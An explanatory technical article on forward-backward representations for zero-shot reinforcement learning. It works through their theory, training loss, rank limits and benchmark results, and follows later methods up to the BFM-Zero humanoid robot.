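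In the two-state environment, suppose half the data come from each state. One exact solution sets B to (1, 0) for state 1 and (0, 1) for state 0, and F to twice the visit counts, to offset ρ = ½. If the reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, z is ½ × 1 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0). For this z, F is (4, 0) for going to state 1 and (2, 2) for going to state 0, so Fᵀz gives the Q-values 2 and 1 from the table. If the reward in state 0 is raised to 3, only z has to be recalculated. It becomes (0.5, 1.5), which selects the opposite policy, with Q-values of 4 for going to state 1 and 6 for going to state 0.

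To send the agent to a state g, the user sets z = B(g). The user can also subtract B for states to avoid:

z = B(g) − λ × (B(h₁) + B(h₂) + …)

The owner of the warehouse robot could therefore name a shelf as the goal and subtract a penalty for the wet patch of floor, which a goal-conditioned policy can't do. The owner still has to choose the penalty's weight λ, which sets how bad the wet floor is and also has to correct for how often each state occurs in the data. Setting z = B(g₁) + B(g₂) sends the agent to the nearer of two goals. Touati and Ollivier tried both kinds of task and show successful example paths, but they don't report success rates.

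A user who can't write the reward as a formula can score some example states, and the agent averages r(s)B(s) over them to estimate the task vector. The examples should follow the same distribution as the training data, or the calculation needs a correction. In Touati and Ollivier's error bound, the term for having only N examples contains a factor of √(d/N), where d is the length of the task vector. A longer vector can distinguish more rewards but takes more examples to estimate.

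Since z is an average over the training data, states missing from the data don't affect it. If a car's data contain no crashes, crash penalties of 10 and 180,000 produce the same z. The user could subtract B for a crashed state directly, but the network would have to extrapolate B to a kind of state it was not trained on.

### The optimality theorem

Touati and Ollivier prove that π_z is an optimal policy for the reward r under these conditions:

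- F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) × ρ(s′) equals the successor measure of π_z exactly, for every z and every pair of starting state and action;
- π_z always takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz;
- the reward is bounded, and z is the average of r(s)B(s) over the same distribution ρ.

The data must also cover every part of the environment that the agent can reach, or an exact F and B may not exist. The policy is optimal only for the discount factor used in training.

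The proof takes only a few lines. Let z_r be the task vector for the reward r. For any z, the Q-function of π_z under this reward is

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) × ρ(s′) × r(s′)
= F(s, a, z)ᵀ(sum over s′ of ρ(s′)r(s′)B(s′))
= F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r

When z = z_r, the selected policy's Q-function is F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r. The policy takes the action that maximises this function in every state, so it is optimal.

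The definition is circular, since F describes policies that F itself determines. Touati and Ollivier show that an exact solution still exists in a finite environment if d is at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 416 for the four-room grid. In a continuous environment, an exact solution would generally need infinitely many numbers. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that with a finite d, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d entries of B. The agent still has a fixed list of features, but they are chosen by training rather than by a designer.

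Approximate solutions come with a guarantee too. If the average error in FᵀB is at most ε from every starting point, the policy's value is within

3ε × (largest absolute reward) / (1 − γ)

of the optimum. This is a weak guarantee in practice. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.98, so that the visit counts from any starting point add up to 50. An average error of 1% of that total makes ε equal to 0.5, and the bound comes to 75. No policy can earn more than 50, so the bound rules nothing out. Whether FB works with a neural network is therefore mostly a matter for experiments.

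### The training loss

The agent can learn M one step at a time because the visit counts obey a simple rule:

visits to s′ = (1 if the next state is s′, otherwise 0) + γ × (visits to s′ from the next state onwards)

In the two-state environment, an agent that goes to state 0 and then always to state 1 makes 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 discounted visit to state 1, as in the table.

Training adjusts F and B to satisfy this rule. In Touati and colleagues' version, the main loss, leaving out a constant, is

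average of (F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) − γF̄(s₁, a₁, z)ᵀB̄(s′))² − 2 × average of F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₁)

Here s, a and s₁ are the state, action and next state of a recorded step, and a₁ is the action that π_z would take in s₁. The state s′ is drawn at random from the data, independently of that step. F̄ and B̄ are copies of F and B that change more slowly, and each update treats them as fixed. This makes the training target more stable.

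The squared term pushes the prediction for s′ before the step towards γ times the prediction after it. By itself, this term would allow the network to predict 0 visits everywhere. The subtracted term prevents that by raising the prediction for s₁, the state the agent entered.

Suppose that in the two-state environment the copies are already correct and the recorded action goes to state 1. If m₁ and m₀ are the products FᵀB for states 1 and 0, the loss is

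½(m₁ − 0.5 × 4)² + ½(m₀ − 0.5 × 0)² − 2m₁

It is smallest at m₁ = 4 and m₀ = 0. Multiplying by ρ = ½ gives 2 visits to state 1 and none to state 0, which is correct. Without the last term, m₁ would be 2, and the count would leave out the visit the agent has just made.

The subtracted term uses the next state itself, so the agent can learn from every recorded step. If the loss instead checked whether the random state s′ was the next state, the agent would learn nothing in a continuous space, because the two would practically never match. The subtracted term also makes it unnecessary to know ρ, since drawing states from the data is enough.

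Another loss term keeps the entries of B at a standard scale and uncorrelated. Without it, F could double and B could halve without changing their product. If the actions are continuous, as with a robot's joints, the agent can't compare them all, so another network learns to choose the action with the highest FᵀZ.

The agent has to practise with many values of z. In Touati and colleagues' experiments, half of these were random directions and half were B(s) for states drawn from the data. No one supplies a reward during training, but each z corresponds to one, so the agent is in effect practising made-up tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues call this "pseudo reward-free" training. Whoever chooses the practice tasks is assuming something about what users will want, and Touati and Ollivier suggest changing these tasks if designers know something about the later rewards.

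Designers can also restrict B's input. When Touati and Ollivier trained an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man from screen images, F received the images but B received only the character's position. The agent could then represent any reward that depends only on position, including those that are not weighted sums of the coordinates. It could not represent a reward for eating dots, because that also depends on whether a dot is still there.

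### What counts as zero-shot

The first experiments mostly tested whether the agent could reach chosen goals. On two mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pac-Man, FB did about as well as methods trained specifically for reaching goals, provided d was large enough. In Ms. Pac-Man it learned faster than a standard algorithm with hindsight experience replay. Because FB is meant to handle any reward, it needed a broader test, which Touati and colleagues began by defining the problem.

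Touati and colleagues define zero-shot reinforcement learning as allowing no further learning or planning once someone specifies the reward. Ideally, the resulting policy should perform about as well as one trained on the same data with the reward known. The method is truly zero-shot if the user gives the reward as an explicit function, but they describe it as "few-shot, zero-planning" if the user gives scored examples.

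A trivial way to satisfy the definition is to train a policy in advance for every possible reward, up to some level of precision. With ten states and 11 possible reward values for each, that would take nearly 26 billion training runs. A practical method has to use what the tasks have in common. For example, knowing how to get from a to b and from b to c helps with getting from a to c.

It is less clear how much computation the agent may do after it receives the reward. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude planning and fine-tuning, because both can create behaviour that the trained agent did not already contain. The strictest standard they propose, "instant extraction", requires that the computation needed to find a policy not grow with the number of policies the agent has learned. FB meets this standard because it calculates z once. Generalised policy improvement compares all the old policies,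 so it fails the standard, although researchers commonly accept such methods as zero-shot.

### The test on 13 tasks

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten methods based on successor features, which differed in how they learned the features. The 13 tasks came from four simulated environments:

- Maze, where a point has to reach 20 different goals (counted as one task);
- Walker, a two-legged figure that has to stand, walk, run or flip;
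- Cheetah, a two-legged runner that has to walk or run, forwards or backwards;
- Quadruped, a four-legged robot that has to stand, walk, run or jump.

The agents couldn't explore for themselves, and learned instead from three existing datasets per environment, collected by the exploration methods RND, APS and Proto. This separated the quality of the learning method from the quality of the exploration. One of the ten alternatives could use only its own dataset, which left 403 combinations of method, task and dataset. Touati and colleagues ran each with ten random seeds.

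The task vector had 50 numbers, or 100 in Maze. After training, the agents received the goal directly in Maze and 10,000 scored examples for each of the other tasks. For comparison, the standard algorithm TD3 trained on the same datasets with each task's reward known from the start.

On average, FB reached 81% of TD3's score, and it reached 85% on the RND data, its best dataset. The next best method, which reached 74%, used successor features that change as little as possible from one state to the next while staying distinct from one another. Only these two methods did well consistently across tasks and datasets. The result showed that one agent, trained without rewards, could come fairly close to agents trained separately for each task.

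Some details make the comparison less clear-cut. Each environment counts equally in the average, so Maze counts as much as all four Walker tasks together. Five of the alternatives failed almost completely in Maze, which greatly lowers their averages. The methods differ little in Quadruped, where successor features based on an untrained, random network beat FB on seven of the eight combinations of task with RND or APS data. Touati and colleagues also chose the training settings by hand using Walker and the RND data, though all the methods shared those settings.

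The percentages also hide how much the agent depends on its data. The table shows some of FB's actual scores.

| Task | APS data | Proto data | RND data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, average of 20 goals | 410 | 326 | 710 |
| Walker, walk | 817 | 917 | 760 |
| Cheetah, run | 267 | 210 | 247 |
| Quadruped, stand | 924 | 287 | 815 |

Scores on Quadruped are poor with the Proto data even when TD3 is given the reward, so the data are probably the cause. Dividing by TD3's score hides this failure, because a poor policy can still reach a high percentage of a poor baseline.

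Touati and colleagues also tested whether an agent trained only to reach goals could handle other rewards. They represented each reward as a weighted combination of goals and gave this combination to a goal-conditioned agent trained on the RND data. The agent reached 84% of TD3's score in Maze and 62% on Quadruped, but only 17% on Walker and 2% on Cheetah. A goal-conditioned agent learns how well each policy reaches its own goal, while FB also learns how often that policy visits every other state, which it needs to add up rewards along the way.

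### Why the long run is easier to compress

FB compresses a huge table of visit counts into short lists of numbers. Touati and colleagues explain why these counts are usually easier to compress than next-step predictions, even though the counts involve more of the future.

A robot barely moves in one step, so predicting its next state is close to predicting that nothing moves, and a model has to keep every detail of the current state to do this. Over many steps, the details of the starting position matter less and less, and only broad patterns remain, such as which room the robot is in.

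An agent moves around a ring of 100 states, stepping left or right at random. Any reward on the ring is a sum of waves, each with a whole number of peaks. For a wave with k peaks, the expected reward one step ahead is the wave multiplied by c = cos(2πk/100), and the expected discounted sum of rewards over all future steps is the wave multiplied by c/(1 − γc). The table shows both factors for γ = 0.99.

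| Peaks around the ring | One step ahead | Discounted long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 4.1 |

A model with few numbers has to drop the weaker waves. For next-step predictions, the wave with ten peaks is 81% as strong as the constant one, so dropping it causes a large error. For long-run predictions, it is only 4% as strong, so dropping it causes a smaller error.

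This may explain why FB usually did better than successor features from a compressed next-step model. On the RND data, for example, FB scored 827 on the Cheetah walking task and the next-step method scored 29. In Maze, however, the next-step method scored higher than FB on all three datasets, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

Compression also loses the fine detail of a reward, because the waves with many peaks carry it. In one of Touati and Ollivier's mazes, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, where it earned nothing. With d = 75, its estimates of value were much less blurred. Touati and Ollivier expect FB to learn smooth rewards first and to blur local detail. A narrow forbidden strip is one such detail, so a user who specifies one would have to check that the agent avoids it.

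### Limits on data and scale

All the environments in the 13-task test were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result. Touati and colleagues note that the algorithms also make sense when outcomes are random, but that the experimental conclusions may then differ. They call the experiments small-scale. On average, the agents did not match TD3.

FB doesn't solve exploration either. The agent can't perform tasks that are too different from the behaviour in its data, whatever reward the user supplies.

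The theorem describes a perfect F and B but does not show that training will find them. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach) calls FB's training objective and learning behaviour "mysterious".

It is also unclear how far the method can scale. FB must summarise the long-run future separately for a wide range of policies, whereas a world model predicts only the next step, and the same predictions serve every policy. Touati and colleagues think that large problems will require building in some prior knowledge about the tasks, for example by giving B only the agent's position, as in Ms. Pac-Man. Designers would then have to decide before training which parts of the world a later reward may depend on.

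## Why one finite representation cannot serve every reward

FB compresses each reward into a task vector of perhaps 50 or 100 numbers. Zheng and colleagues analyzed what this compression can lose and whether training finds the right F and B. In their analysis, the reward can depend on the action as well as the state.

### Rewards that disappear

In a finite environment, the successor measure of a policy is a square table with one row and one column for each state-action pair. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the table has full rank. A product FᵀB can't have a rank higher than d, the length of the lists, so an exact representation needs lists with at least one number per state-action pair. Touati and Ollivier had already shown that this length is enough. Computing the lists more accurately with a larger neural network doesn't help, because their length sets the limit.

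If the reward depends only on the state, one number per state is enough, as in the two-state environment of the last section. But most environments have far more than 100 states.

With a shorter vector, some rewards vanish. Suppose two states each make up half the data, and B is a single number, equal to 1 for both. If the reward is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 0, the task vector is

z = ½ × 1 × 1 + ½ × (−1) × 1 = 0

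The predicted value Fᵀz is then 0 for every action. Yet if the agent can choose its next state and γ is 0.5, going to state 1 and staying there has a value of 2. Multiplying the reward by 100 raises the true value to 200 but leaves the prediction at 0. Zheng and colleagues prove that whenever d is too small, some non-zero reward maps to z = 0, and scaling up that reward can make the error arbitrarily large. In the four-room grid, a reward has 416 dimensions, one for each state-action pair. With d = 50, changing the reward along at least 366 independent directions has no effect on z.

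The error in this example can be made as large as one likes only by scaling up the reward. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the error can't exceed 2.

A more practical worry is that an ordinary reward can contain the lost part. A reward of 3 in state 1 and 1 in state 0 gives z = 2, and so does the reverse. The agent follows the same policy for both, although it should go to state 1 for the first and state 0 for the second. The user cannot tell from z = 2 that anything was lost.

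However, a wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong policy. The harm depends on which rewards the representation loses. Suppose B is 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 0. Then z is half the difference between the rewards in the two states, and its sign shows which state has the higher reward. That is all the agent needs to act optimally. The representation now loses the reward that is 1 in both states, but every policy is equally good for that reward.

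### F and the policy depend on each other

Even with enough dimensions, training might not reach the exact solution. If an agent learns the visit counts of one fixed policy, however, each update multiplies the gap between any two estimates by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 50 updates reduce the gap to at most about 0.5% of its original size. In the standard proof of convergence, this shrinking is why every starting point leads to the same answer.

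An FB update does not always shrink the gap between two estimates, because F determines the policy whose visits F is supposed to predict. In the exact solution for the two-state environment, F at z = (0.5, 0) is (4, 0) for going to state 1 and (2, 2) for going to state 0. Fᵀz is therefore 2 for state 1 and 1 for state 0, so the agent goes to state 1. Swapping the two entries in every F and every B leaves all the products FᵀB unchanged, and so the predicted visit counts too. But Fᵀz becomes 0 for state 1 and stays 1 for state 0, so the agent goes to state 0 and the next update uses a different policy. The two estimates predict the same visits before that update and different visits after it.

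Zheng and colleagues point out that this rules out only the usual proof of convergence. Whether FB converges remains an open question. They also trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions, using d = 9 so that compression could not be the problem. After 100,000 training steps, the squared error in FB's visit ratios had levelled off at about 0.04.

### Improving once on the behaviour in the data

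The proposed alternative, one-step FB, removes this circular dependency. F no longer takes z as an input, and it describes only the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data. During training, the next action comes from the data instead of from π_z. Once someone supplies a reward, the agent computes z as before and picks the action with the highest Fᵀz.

In the three-state environment, all of one-step FB's errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. The comparison with FB is uneven because FB has to fit a different policy for every z, while one-step FB fits only one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods have different targets and measure each method against its own target.

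The drawback of one-step FB is that it improves on the behaviour policy only once. Suppose a robot can take a prize worth 1 immediately or enter a room with two levers, one worth 10 and the other −10. In the data, the robot pulled each lever half the time, so entering the room has an average value of 0, and one-step FB takes the prize. An optimal agent would enter the room and pull the good lever, which is worth 9 at γ = 0.9. One-step FB would also pull the good lever if it started in the room, but its estimate of the value of entering is based on how the robot pulled the levers in the data. The method amounts to generalised policy improvement with a library of one policy.

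Zheng and colleagues compared it with FB and five other zero-shot methods on 46 tasks in ten domains. The first four domains in the table come from the ExORL benchmark and the rest from OGBench. Scores for Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped are out of 1,000, those for the Jaco robot arm are out of 250, and the others are success rates.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
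| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Large maze | 25% | 30% | 34% (HILP) |
| Maze with teleporters | 16% | 11% | 29% (ICVF) |
| Moving a cube | 2% | 3% | 30% (HILP) |
| Drawer, window and cube | 6% | 8% | 19% (HILP) |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12% | 14% | 13% (TD-JEPA) |
| Drawer, window and cube, from images | 13% | 16% | 11% (TD-JEPA) |

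One-step FB beat FB in eight of the ten domains. The paper's abstract gives the average gain as 24%, but its results section gives it as 1.4 times, which matches the average of the ten ratios in the table. The gains vary widely between domains. Quadruped contributes most of the gain in points, while an improvement from 2% to 3% on the cube counts as a 50% gain.

FB may also have been a weak baseline. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. On data from the same exploration method, their FB agent scored 506 on Walker's walking task, compared with 760 in Touati and colleagues' test. The settings differ, but the gap is large enough that it is hard to say how much of the gain would remain against a better-tuned FB.

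Both versions did badly when the robot arm had to reach a precise arrangement of objects. Zheng and colleagues suspect the reward is too sparse, so z depends on B at a single goal. ICVF and HILP, which often did better on these tasks, explicitly learn how far apart states are.

### Rewards that people are likely to ask for

Users may never ask for the rewards that a compressed model loses. On the ring of 100 states, these are rewards that rise and fall many times around the ring, while most users want a robot to walk, run or reach a place. If so, the sensible aim is good average performance on likely rewards.

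Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, shows how to train for the highest expected return under a prior. The designer chooses this prior, which is a probability distribution over the rewards that users might supply. Any finite representation z maps some different rewards to the same value. Ollivier proves that the best policy for each value of z is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share it.

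If the two rewards that both gave z = 2 are equally likely, their average is 2 in each state, so the agent has no reason to prefer either state. If the reward favouring state 1 is twice as common as the other, the average is 2.33 in state 1 and 1.67 in state 0, so the agent should always go to state 1. That is the wrong choice for the third of users whose reward favours state 0.

Ollivier works out the training method for several priors over rewards. Under the white noise prior, the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other state. The Dirichlet prior makes rewards similar in states that follow one another. Other priors put the reward at one random goal, or at several goals with random positive or negative weights. Ollivier regards these priors as uninformative and suggests mixing them to improve the chance of covering what users want.

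But they favour different rewards. White noise gives a wave with ten peaks around the ring the same variance as a wave with one. The Dirichlet prior divides the variance of each wave by

2 × (1 − cos(2πk/100)) + α

where k is the number of peaks and α is a small constant that the designer chooses. At α = 0.01, the wave with one peak gets about 28 times the variance of the wave with ten. If the agent has room for only a few features, this prior makes it more likely to lose fine details such as a narrow forbidden strip. Raising α to 1 cuts the ratio to about 1.4. So the designer still makes a choice about the reward before training, only now it concerns a whole population of rewards.

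Choosing a method means choosing a prior over rewards, even if the method never mentions one. The usual way of using successor features is to replace a reward with the closest weighted sum of features. Ollivier shows that this is optimal on average when rewards are drawn from a white noise prior. It generally isn't optimal if users mostly ask the agent to reach particular goals.

### The best features for a given length

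In *SUAF*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ask which k features to keep if all rewards of a given size are equally likely. They compress the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. B = (1, −1) worked in the two-state environment because it kept this difference and dropped the rest.

Like one-step FB, SUAF describes the behaviour policy. It computes an action's immediate reward exactly and compresses only the later effects. These split into pairs of features with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and Tang and colleagues prove that keeping the k strongest pairs is the best choice on average and in the worst case. For rewards of size 1, the squared errors are

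average: (γ/(1 − γ))² × (σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …)/m

worst case: (γ/(1 − γ))² × σₖ₊₁²

where m is the number of state-action pairs that the policy can reach after the first step. Suppose γ is 0.9, m is 100, and the strengths are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that keeps only the strongest pair has an average squared error of 0.04 and a worst-case error of 3.24. The worst reward is thus 80 times as bad as the average one, which supports the reply to Zheng and colleagues as long as users' rewards really do resemble random ones.

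SUAF scored 445 on Walker, 375 on Cheetah, 35% in the large maze and 21% on moving a cube. It beat FB on all four, but ICVF did much better than SUAF on Walker, as did HILP on the cube. In three small finite environments, Tang and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement over the behaviour policy each method achieved on held-out rewards. SUAF achieved 87%, 64% and 30%, while the best competitor in each environment achieved 47%, 39% and 9%. On the other rewards, FB and TD-JEPA beat SUAF in two of the three environments.

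Tang and colleagues also describe retraining every method on the larger benchmarks with some tasks held out. Their reported scores for standing and walking are identical to those from the original test, so I would not count them as separate evidence.

### Drawing practice tasks from the data

Using a longer task vector to address the rank limit can make training worse. Many zero-shot methods train the agent on task vectors that point in random directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that in high dimensions the agent learns very little from most of these tasks, because its possible behaviours differ in only a few directions.

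They summarise each policy by its discounted total of features, and measure how much the returns of different policies vary on a random task. On average, this variance is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

where each λ is the variance of the policies' totals along one direction. Suppose policies differ in five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The average variance of their returns is 0.1 with 50 dimensions and 0.005 with 1,000. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same return, and training noise can swamp the difference.

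Bendib and colleagues base the practice tasks on recorded behaviour instead. They cut stretches of random length from the data, add up the discounted features along each one, and scale the sum to length 1. The resulting vector z is the task on which that stretch scores highest, though other behaviour may score higher on that task. They fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw the practice tasks from it.

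Training on tasks from the data raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average across Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped. It did better than training on random directions in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. The difference grew with the length of the vector. With 750 or 1,000 dimensions, agents trained on random directions almost completely failed on Cheetah and Walker, while those trained on tasks from the data still performed fairly well. Adding random directions to the tasks from the data generally made the results worse.

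This replaces the designer's prior with one that depends on who or what collected the data. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that it may underrepresent behaviour that is possible but rare in the recordings. Their test tasks, such as walking, running and jumping, are the sort of coordinated movement the method favours. The method may help much less when a user wants something the robot has hardly ever done.

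### Actions missing from the data

A long task vector and a well-chosen prior can't make up for information missing from the data. More data of the same kind would reduce the noise in estimates from a small dataset, but it wouldn't fix a narrow dataset that leaves out whole kinds of behaviour. If a robot only walked forwards, a million more forward steps would not show what happens when it walks backwards. Gaps of this kind are probably why FB did so badly on Quadruped with one of Touati and colleagues' three datasets.

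When actions are missing from the data, the agent tends to become too optimistic as well as uncertain. Suppose ten actions in some state are all worth 0, and the data contain only one of them. The network has to guess the values of the other nine. If its errors are random with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the nine guesses will be about 1.5 on average. The policy picks the action with the highest guess, and at γ = 0.9 training adds about 1.3 to the estimated value of the previous step. An agent that could act in the environment would try the action and discover the mistake, but one that learns only from recorded data keeps using the inflated value in training.

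*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) reports clear signs of bad estimates in FB's predicted visit counts on two Walker tasks. Many were negative, which is impossible for a visit count, and others were enormous. An earlier remedy, which lowers the estimates for unseen actions and raises those for recorded ones, only partly fixed the problem.

The BREEZE method estimates the value of the next state from recorded actions alone, so it doesn't have to guess the value of an unrecorded action. Its loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data and worth 0 and 10. An ordinary squared loss would give the state a value of 5. If underestimates count nine times as much, the estimate V that minimises the loss satisfies 0.9 × (10 − V) = 0.1 × V, so V is 9, which is close to the value of the better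 action.

BREEZE also keeps the policy near the data:

π_z(a | s) is proportional to μ(a | s) × exp(α × advantage of a)

Here μ is the behaviour policy, and α sets how strongly the learned policy favours better actions. An action with μ = 0 keeps a probability of 0, however high its estimated value. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues report the best or nearly the best performance on ExORL and on a set of kitchen tasks, with both full datasets and small samples. The method also uses more expressive networks, which seem to improve performance in their own right, although enlarging FB's original networks brought no measurable improvement.

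One-step FB avoids part of the same problem because its training takes the next action from the data. This may partly explain why it scores 645 on Quadruped, against FB's 246. But one-step FB also removes F's dependence on z, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Staying near the data limits a policy when the data are poor. If every recorded driver brakes late, a policy of this form can choose the earliest braking on record, but it can't brake any earlier, even if the user's reward makes that the best thing to do. Someone would have to collect data that include earlier braking first.

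## A humanoid robot given its tasks after training: BFM-Zero

A humanoid robot may not learn much unless its policy stays close to recorded behaviour, even though this limits what the policy can do. A body with dozens of joints tends to fall over when it tries actions at random, so unguided exploration rarely produces useful data. BFM-Zero, from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, combines FB with recordings of human movement and runs on a real robot. It is a behavioural foundation model, a single pretrained policy that people can give many tasks after training through a task vector.

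### Meta Motivo, the simulated forerunner

BFM-Zero builds on Meta Motivo. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Motivo to control a simulated human figure. They say plain FB falls short for such a body because it depends on good data, and because the limited length of its task vector means that training does little to favour useful policies over useless ones. In practice, FB tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about.

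Good data alone did not solve the problem. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline version of FB on 30 million steps recorded from their own method, it still did much worse than the method itself. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports scores for eight crawling tasks, each out of 300. Plain FB scored between 1 and 43, and Meta Motivo's method between 15 and 192.

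That method, FB-CPR, lets the agent practise in the simulator and also gives it about 29 hours of motion capture. These recordings show how people's bodies moved, but include no actions, rewards or task labels. The agent first turns each clip into a task vector:

z = average of B(s) over the states in the clip

The policy for that z then acts in the simulator. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the states in the clip from the states the policy produces. Its output D(s, z) is the estimated probability that a state came from the recording, and the policy earns a style reward of

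log(D(s, z) / (1 − D(s, z)))

This is 0 if the discriminator can't tell the difference, about 2.2 if it is 90% sure that the state came from a person, and −2.2 if it is 90% sure that it came from the policy. A further network learns the Q-function for this reward, and the policy chooses actions to maximise

F(s, a, z)ᵀz + α × Q_style(s, a, z)

The first term is the usual FB estimate of how well an action serves the task. The designer chooses α, which sets how much weight human likeness gets relative to that estimate. Because the discriminator receives z, it compares a walking policy with recordings of walking rather than with human movement in general. When the discriminator did not receive z, the agent became worse at copying motions, though its scores on reward tasks hardly changed.

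Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Meta Motivo on 45 rewards for behaviours such as walking at a set speed, raising the arms and crawling. It averaged 152 out of 300, while TD3, trained from scratch on each reward, averaged 250. Task by task, Meta Motivo reached 61% of TD3's score on average, and a larger version reached 72%. Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to work out a new task and carry out a ten-second episode. An idealised planner scored somewhat higher but took at least 30 minutes per episode.

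Fifty people also watched clips of both agents on the same tasks. They judged that the agents solved the reward tasks about equally often, despite TD3's higher scores, but found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. Many of these rewards, like those behind the flailing gaits in the BIRD study, don't specify how the limbs should move, and Meta Motivo uses human recordings to fill this gap.

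The recordings also have to discourage fast, unnatural movements. Many of the 45 rewards penalize large control actions for this purpose, but B describes only states, so the task vector can't encode a preference about actions. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they rely entirely on pretraining to prevent such movements.

### Training for a real robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. All the training takes place in simulation, where 1,024 robots take about 192 million steps in total. At 50 steps per second, that is equivalent to 44 days of continuous movement. The human data are 40 recordings totalling about 2.4 hours.

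A policy that works in one simulator may depend on details that are wrong for the real robot, so the training varies the physics. It changes the mass of each body part by up to 5%, shifts the centre of mass by up to 2 centimetres, varies the friction, adds sensor noise and pushes the robot. The policy receives only what the real robot can measure, such as joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity, together with a short history. The networks that evaluate the policy during training also receive exact information from the simulator, including the body's height and velocity.

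After training, the user can specify a task in three ways, each of which becomes a list of 256 numbers:

- For a reward, z is the average of r(s)B(s) over a sample of states, by default 400,000 of them from training.
- For a target pose, z is B(s) for that pose with all velocities set to zero.
- For a motion, z is the sum of B(s) over the next few states of the motion, recalculated as the motion proceeds. The window is eight steps long in simulation and three on the robot.

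The same policy network then takes z as input in all three cases. Since the first formula is an average, the vector for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their vectors. A user can therefore combine tasks by adding their rewards. When given the sum of a reward for walking backwards and one for raised arms, the real robot did both at once.

### Scores in simulation

Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealised one whose policy had access to the full state and whose simulator never varied. The reward column in the table shows the average over 24 tasks. An episode has 500 steps, each worth at most 1, so the maximum is 500. The errors measure the distance between the robot's joint angles and the target's, so lower is better.

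| Model | Simulator | Reward | Pose error | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | Isaac, fixed physics | 299.3 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Deployable | Isaac, varied physics | 221.9 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Deployable | MuJoCo, varied physics | 207.3 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

Moving to the deployable model lowered the reward score by 26%, but raised the pose error by 11% and the tracking error by only 2%. The second simulator, which the model had not trained in, made little further difference. Rewards are the weakest of the three ways to specify a task, although they are the most flexible. Li and colleagues partly blame the test rewards, many of which are zero unless the robot gets the behaviour nearly right.

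They also suspect the calculation of z. Each repetition uses a different random sample of states, so one reward can produce several policies. Scores were fairly consistent for slow walking, but a few of the policies for standing still did very badly. On the real robot, different samples for a single arm-raising reward produced visibly different behaviours. Li and colleagues present this as useful variety, but it also means the reward doesn't fully determine what the robot will do.

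The behaviour also depends on where the user's sample of states comes from, even if the reward stays the same. States from the human recordings gave better policies for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while states from the agent's own practice worked better for turning, crouching and walking with the body low.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies another weakness in this step. The usual calculation finds the closest overall fit to the reward across all states, so it can be inaccurate in the states with the highest rewards, which a good policy should seek out. The paper proposes a way to correct the task vector without retraining the agent.

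A longer vector z helps up to a point. When z was calculated from the human recordings, the average reward score rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. Searching for a better z recovered the lost performance on selected tasks, so the largest model could perform those tasks, but the formula had not produced a good enough z for them.

### Trials on the robot

A single model ran all the real-world trials without further training. The G1 copied dances, fighting moves and several styles of walking, including some taken from ordinary video. It moved smoothly through a series of target poses, and when one pose was physically impossible, it settled into a natural pose close to the target. When a reward specified the task, it walked at set speeds, raised its arms, sat and crouched. It kept its balance when people kicked or pushed it, and stood up again after they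 dragged it to the ground.

These demonstrations are mostly qualitative, so they don't show how often the robot succeeds. Li and colleagues measured tracking error only on a set of six motions. The robot still tracks recognisable motions, but its error averaged 1.14, more than 40% higher than the 0.80 in the simulator with varied physics. They divide the difference by 29 joints and describe it as only 0.0117 radians per joint, or less than a degree. This understates the difference, because the error is the square root of the sum of squared joint errors. If the errors were equal across joints, each joint would be off by about 12 degrees on the robot and 9 in simulation.

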